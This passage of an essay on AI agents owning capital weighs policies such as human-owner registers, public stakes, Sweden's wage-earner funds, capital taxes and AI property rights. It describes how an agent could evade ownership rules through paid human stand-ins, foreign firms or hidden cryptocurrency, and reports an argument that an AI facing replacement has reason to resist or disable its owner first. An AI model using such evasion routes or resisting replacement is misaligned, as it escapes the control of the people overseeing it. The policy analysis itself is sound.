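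Barnett then argues that what a mind is made of should not decide whether it may live freely. Parents let their children grow up, gain legal rights and perhaps become powerful, even if the children's values differ from their own. Barnett also imagines genetically engineered people who are allowed no purpose except serving their parents, and whose parents forcibly rewrite any other wishes they develop. Most of us would find that horrifying, and Barnett sees little moral difference between it and training sophisticated AIs only to obey. On this view, the agents' owning 90% of wealth in the example is not a loss to the world, because their preferences count too.

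The argument depends on AI agents having preferences or experiences that matter morally. Barnett thinks advanced agents probably will, partly because consciousness seems common among animals and so may arise in AIs that behave similarly. Even if agents matter morally, that doesn't settle how much they should own. Software can be copied, so if every mind had an equal claim, whoever made the most copies could claim nearly everything. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued in reply to Barnett that a state that paid AIs a basic income would go bankrupt unless it limited how many AIs anyone could create.

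Duvenaud asked whether the proposal in Millidge's essay amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. People who gain power usually approve of the result and consider themselves worthy of moral concern. Duvenaud doubts that AIs in power would extend that concern to people, especially if people seemed not to care about their own position. His argument doesn't settle whether AIs deserve moral concern, but it shows a weakness in the peaceful scenario, which depends on people keeping their rights after they lose the power to enforce them.

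In the discussion Kulveit started, another participant asked Barnett about AIs that lawfully buy up farmland until many people can't support themselves. Barnett agreed this would be bad but thought it unlikely, because an automated economy would be rich enough to support everyone through dividends, welfare, charity and family help. The participant doubted that such an economy would by default produce more of what people need. The food example suggests that dividends could be enough for people whose capital had grown, while everyone else would depend on welfare, charity and family help.

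It also matters who gets to decide. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right action maximises total wellbeing, and might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs. The wider public's moral views are much more varied. Barnett, who helped start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, does give weight to people alive today. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* argued in 2024 that even a cure for ageing would not justify raising the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points.

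### People who own almost nothing

An average can rise tenfold while many people gain nothing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Growiec and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.75 for wealth in the US and one above 0.9 for listed shares.

Suppose the 100 units of wealth at the start belong to 100 people. Ten of them own 9 each, forty own 0.25 each, and fifty own nothing. If every fortune grows tenfold, average wealth rises from 1 to 10, but the fifty still own nothing, as they would if the human share had stayed at 100% and the average had risen to 100.

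Dilution of capital has little direct effect on these fifty people. They lose their wages when AI replaces their work, whether the AI belongs to a person or to itself. Richer buyers may then drive up their rent, and they have no land or shares that rise in value to compensate. Transfers funded by taxing AI agents are worth as much to them as transfers funded by taxing billionaires, provided that the government can still collect the tax.

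## Which rules could keep new capital in human hands?

A law requiring every firm to have a human owner would nominally set the leakage rate λ to zero, but an agent could evade it by paying a person to pose as the owner, founding its firm abroad or holding assets that no register covers. Public stakes in new firms would lower λ if the public paid less for them than they were worth, and taxes could return some of what agents had already gained. Some scholars instead favour letting AI systems own property, because they expect this to make the systems safer and the economy richer.

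### Requiring a human owner

In the earlier example, an agent builds a firm worth 50 with 10 of outside money. If every firm needed a human beneficial owner, some person would own, from the first day, the 40 that the agent would otherwise own. People would then hold all 140 units of wealth, and λ would be zero. Delaware's draft bill would apply a similar rule only to its AI-run companies.

A ban on AI ownership would also cover cash, patents and digital tokens that an agent holds outside any firm. But the law would also need to name a default owner for these assets, such as the person or company that runs the agent. Otherwise, the agent could go on using property that belongs to nobody, as it might in a company with no members.

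*How to Count AIs* describes how a government could enforce human ownership. To do business, an agent would have to act through a registered A-corp. The agent would sign each contract or payment with a secret digital key, and the other party's software would check the signature against a public register within milliseconds. The register could also record limits, such as a maximum of $10,000 per deal, and any larger deal would fail.

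Businesses would have to check these registrations, much as banks must check their customers' identities, and could share liability for any harm if they didn't. *How to Count AIs* argues that a voluntary register would not be enough, because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "activity passport" that ties each agent or robot above a certain size to a registered legal owner, who pays the tax on what it produces. That owner can be a company, so the passport would have the same weakness as Delaware's draft unless officials traced each company to the people behind it. An agent might also split its work among many small programs, each below the threshold.

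### How an agent could keep its wealth anyway

Suppose an AI agent pays someone $50,000 a year to hold all the shares in a firm worth $50 million and follow the agent's instructions. The share register lists a human owner, and official figures count the $50 million as human wealth, although the agent controls all of it.

This arrangement is risky for the agent because the stand-in legally owns the firm and could sell it and keep the money. The agent could hardly sue, because a law that stops it from owning property would probably also stop it from enforcing their deal. It could reduce the risk by dividing the firm among a hundred stand-ins, or by keeping the passwords and customer data to itself. Even so, stand-ins seem more likely to hide many small fortunes than a few huge ones.

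A bigger gap is that foreign countries may let agents own capital. Suppose countries that produce 90% of the world's growth allow only human owners, while in the rest agents keep half of the growth. The worldwide λ is then 5%, and the human share of wealth halves after 20 doublings of total wealth. But agents would have a reason to move to the permissive countries. If half of the world's growth took place there, λ would be 25%, and the human share would halve after four doublings.

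Countries with large markets could resist this by requiring foreign firms to prove who owns them before selling there. *How to Count AIs* predicts that rules in major economies would give other countries strong incentives to adopt similar ones. It also suggests that countries could recognise each other's A-corps, as they already do with companies. Refusing market access would have less effect if agents in permissive countries traded mostly with one another.

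An agent could also hold wealth outside any register, such as cryptocurrency in a wallet that only it can open. Hidden money is hard to seize, but it is hard to turn into a large business, because inspectors can visit data centres, factories and land. Registers are weak even for ordinary companies. *How to Count AIs* notes that US federal rules on reporting a company's owners exempt companies formed in the US.

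### A public stake at founding

A government could instead take part of each new firm. Suppose a public fund owned by all citizens automatically gets 20% of the agent's firm for free. The investors still want shares worth the 10 they put in, so the fund's 20% comes out of the agent's stake. The table compares this with a fund that buys the same 20% at the full price of 10. Without a public stake, λ is 100%, because the new firm is the only source of growth in this example and the agent keeps all of that growth.

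| | Agent's wealth | Human wealth | Human share | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public stake | 40 | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| Fund gets 20% free at founding | 30 | 110 | 79% | 75% |
| Fund buys 20% later for 10 | 40 | 100 | 71% | 100% |

The later purchase does not change λ because the agent receives the full value of its shares in cash, as in the earlier example of buying the founder out.

Across a whole economy, λ falls in proportion to what the free stakes take from agents. If they took a quarter of what agents would otherwise have kept, a λ of 10% would fall to 7.5%. The human share would then halve after about 13 doublings of total wealth instead of ten.

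Syed and colleagues propose much smaller stakes of 1–5%, and only in firms that receive major public research grants, public computing power or government contracts. A 5% stake in the example would lower λ only to about 94%, and an agent could avoid giving up the stake by turning down public support.

If the public fund took larger stakes, some firms would never start. Suppose a project needs 10 from outside investors and would be worth 12. If the fund takes 20% of the shares, the remaining 80% are worth 9.6, so the investors would lose money even if they got all of them. The project doesn't go ahead, although it would have added 2 to the world's wealth.

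The 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, proposed a national fund that would distribute money and shares to all adult citizens. Companies above a certain value would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value by transferring shares to the fund. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash.

If an agent owned all of a company that paid this tax, its stake would fall to 78% after ten years and to half after about 27. But small companies would be exempt, so the agent would keep its whole founder's surplus until the company grew large. If people already owned the company, the tax would move wealth from shareholders to other citizens and leave the human share unchanged.

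Growiec and colleagues describe a similar plan by Garman (2025), in which large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. Garman would base each firm's contribution on its domestic sales, so that a firm couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden debated a compulsory transfer of shares for more than a decade. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner and Anna Hedborg, researchers for the trade union confederation LO, proposed that companies issue new shares every year to funds owned by the unions. Swedish unions had limited their wage demands, which left some companies with unusually large profits. The plan would have turned part of those profits into capital for workers.

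Each company would have issued voting shares worth 20% of its gross profits every year, according to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question*. As Bruenig, in *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, points out, this takes no cash out of the company. The existing shareholders pay through dilution. If r is a year's profits as a fraction of the company's market value, and nothing else changes the number of shares, then

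funds' fraction after n years = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2r)^n.

If r is 10%, the company issues 2% more shares each year, and the funds own half of it after 35 years. This takes 70 years if r is 5% and 18 years if r is 20%, so the funds would have come to own half of the most profitable companies first. The old owners would not necessarily have become poorer, because their shares in a company that reinvested a 10% profit would still have gained about 7.8% a year.

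Meidner estimated that the funds would own most of the Swedish economy within a few decades. In one projection for Volvo, employees would gain working control in five years and a majority within 20. At a steady pace, a fund that reaches half of the shares in 20 years has about 16% after five, which is enough to control a company only if no other shareholder has a large block.

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976, but the Social Democrats, the unions' allies, lost power that September. The law that parliament passed in December 1983 was much weaker. It set up five regional funds and financed them with a tax on profits and wages, according to nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s*. Together, the funds could not exceed 17.5 billion kronor. None could own more than 8% of a company, so the five could hold at most 40% of it.

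The encyclopedia article *Employee funds* explains that the enacted funds also bought existing shares on the stock market instead of receiving new ones. Each purchase was like the case in the last row of the table above, where the fund pays the full price. Only the tax that financed the purchases took anything from the companies' owners.

The funds stopped operating in 1990, and Carl Bildt's Conservative-led government dismantled them after taking office in 1991. Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, uses archives to show that the Social Democratic leaders had already removed the original plan's radical parts before most of the business campaign that is usually blamed for its defeat. The leaders had built the welfare state on a mixed economy with private owners and didn't want to replace that economy. Many party members supported the original plan, but they did not organise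 against their leaders.

German unions had earlier split over a similar idea. One plan would have required companies with profits above 200,000 marks to hand over 4–15% of those profits as shares. The union confederation's council backed it in 1973 by only 55 votes to 52. The metalworkers' union argued that the plan would give workers little real control and make it harder to demand higher wages.

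Québec's largest union confederation took a gentler approach in 1983 with a fund that relies on voluntary savings and tax breaks. Businesses hardly opposed it, and by 2020 it held $15.6 billion. But a fund that invests people's savings at market prices does not lower λ.

Opponents of a plan that takes decades have many elections in which to stop it. The plan could also be too slow for an AI boom. If profits were 30% of market value, Meidner's formula would give the funds only a quarter of each company after five years. If total wealth grew by 30% a year and λ was 50%, the human share would fall from 100% to about 52% over the same five years.

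### Taxing what agents own

Once agents own capital, a government could tax its growth at a rate τ (the Greek letter tau) and give the money to people. Suppose all capital earns the same return and people save everything they receive. The human share stops falling when the tax returns as much wealth to people as leaks to agents, which happens when

h = τ / (τ + λ).

With a λ of 10% and a τ of 40%, the human share settles at 80%, however fast the economy grows. If people spend the tax revenue instead of saving it, the tax still slows the growth of AI-owned wealth but adds nothing to human wealth, so the human share settles at 1 − λ/τ, or 75%.

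A tax on the value of AI-owned capital would have to rise with economic growth to have the same effect. The table shows where the human share settles when λ is 10%.

| Tax on AI-owned capital | Growth of the economy | People save the money | People spend the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of its value each year | 3% | 89% | 88% |
| 2.5% of its value each year | 30% | 45% | Falls towards zero |
| 40% of its growth | 3% or 30% | 80% | 75% |

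One argument for universal basic capital over cash payments when growth is fast is that people who receive shares they can't sell save by default. Growiec and colleagues think the holdings should not be transferable, because otherwise a few people could buy them up and inequality would return. But paying for basic capital by taxing other people would spread human wealth more evenly without raising humans' share of total wealth.

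Growiec and colleagues expect chips, robots and other physical capital to earn nearly all income in the long run, so they favour taxing that capital or giving people a share in it. A tax on AI services, sometimes called a token tax, would raise less and less as software's share of income shrank. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax, but it would miss earnings that agents use for something other than human consumption, such as building more machines.

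Land can't move abroad, and meters already measure electricity use, so taxes on both would be hard to avoid. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, which limits what a land tax could raise unless land became much scarcer.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, countries would agree to confine AI-run industry to special zones and to cap how many robots and how much computing power it could build. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the state would pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend".

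Permits could capture some of the founder's surplus before an agent built anything. If a robot costs 100 to make and is worth 150, bidders would pay up to 50 for a scarce permit to build it. Growiec and colleagues consider this harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, especially if governments watch the zones closely. But capping the number of permits would also limit growth.

### Who holds the shares

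Trammell and Ho explain that a universal basic income, which gives citizens cash rather than capital, depends on the government continuing to tax companies that may leave the country. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds assets for the state, receives its dividends wherever those companies move, and so do citizens who hold their own shares. Alaska's fund pays out dividends, while Norway's helps to finance public services.

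A state fund could also invest in private firms that aren't open to small savers, and it could use its votes as a large shareholder. Citizens would then depend on the state to act for them. Universal basic capital avoids this dependence, but millions of small shareholders would find it hard to vote together.

As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines with a "kill switch", so that people could halt production as workers do in a strike. They acknowledge that a badly designed version would be immensely risky, and they doubt that people need this much control to keep receiving support, because developed countries already make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value. But the taxpayers who fund those transfers are people, and the transfers might not last if agents owned most of the capital.

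### The case for letting AI own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that keeping all capital in human hands could be dangerous. They consider a capable AI whose goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. The company would prefer to replace it with an AI whose goals match better, so the AI has a reason to resist. If each side expects the other to try to disable it, each does better by acting first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides act rationally but end up worse off than if they had left each other alone.

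Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that people and AIs could make many small deals. For example, an AI might provide a new medicine in return for computing power. Each side would then lose future trade if it attacked the other. A promise of peace would not solve the problem of attacks, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful one.

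Fighting also destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. In one example, each side has an even chance of winning, but a war would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would be better off with a peaceful division that gave each more than that.

Critics worry that AIs with property could use their wealth to become powerful enough to attack humans successfully. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would raise this risk if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves. They still think that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger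 than to increase it.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for AIs that have their own goals and that people can't fully control. If developers can make agents loyal, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't arise, and giving those agents property would only increase λ. The proposed limits would also be hard to enforce against an agent rich enough to hide its actions. Salib and Goldstein also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, in which people own the A-corps, so they don't treat AI ownership as the only way to give agents incentives.

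Some experts fear that rights would also outlaw switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and practical under AI rights as when the law treats AIs as objects. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. This would move valuable assets from people to AIs before the AIs had founded any firms. The penalties that Salib and Goldstein rely on would also be weaker if courts couldn't take those assets away.

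The economic argument for letting agents keep some of what they earn is that they will do better work. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares agents owned by their makers to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything. It cites research finding that the end of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39–86% and its GDP by nearly 18%. Unlike the serfs' gains, however, the agents' gains would not count as human income. It is also uncertain whether unpaid agents would hold back effort as people do.

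Windfall Trust imagines that agents with rights end up consuming half of all resources, but that faster growth eventually makes output more than twice what it would have been without those rights, so people still end up with more. If rights raised growth from 10% to 12% a year, output would take about 38 years to reach twice what it would have been.

The example also assumes that the agents' part stays at half. If λ is constant, the human share keeps falling, and people gain in the long run only if

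(1 − λ) × growth with AI property rights > growth without them.

With growth rates of 12% and 10%, λ would have to stay below about 17%. If λ were 20%, human wealth would grow by 9.6% a year, and people would fall further behind what they could have had by owning everything themselves.

Windfall Trust proposes reducing inequality by taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether people or AIs hold them. The companies that build agents could also receive part of the agents' earnings, which would lower λ. But Salib and Goldstein warn that an extortionate tax would destroy the benefits of giving AIs property.

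### What a country could do alone

The proposals differ in how much they depend on other countries. The ratings in this table are rough, because no country has tried any of these rules on AI owners.

| | Main way to evade it | Likely cost to growth | Need for international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner for every firm | Stand-ins and foreign firms | Low, unless agents work much better for pay | High, but large markets can set terms of entry |
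| Free public stake at founding | Founding the firm abroad | Moderate, because some projects stop being worthwhile | Moderate |
| Yearly tax paid in shares | Staying small or moving abroad | Low to moderate, because firms keep their cash | Moderate, and lower if based on domestic sales |
| Permits for chips and robots | Building outside the agreed zones | High, because the cap limits growth | Very high |
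| Capital tax with cash payments | Moving capital or hiding profits | Rises with the tax rate | High |
| Universal basic capital or a sovereign fund | Avoiding whatever tax pays for it | Depends on the tax | Lower once the public holds the shares |
| AI property rights with taxes | Hiding wealth from the tax | Possibly negative, if agents work better | High, if agents can move to avoid the tax |

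A country acting alone could most easily control what an agent can't take abroad, such as land, electricity and access to local customers. It could require a human owner for access to any of these, and take a public stake in new firms in case some owners are stand-ins for agents. The stake would keep part of each firm in human hands even if nobody discovered who really controlled the firm.

Both rules would be easier to introduce now than later. No agent is known to own a firm, so a human-ownership rule would take nothing from any existing owner. Meidner's funds threatened shareholders who already had wealth and political allies. If agents build up large fortunes first, they and the people who profit from working with them will have the same reason to resist as those shareholders had.
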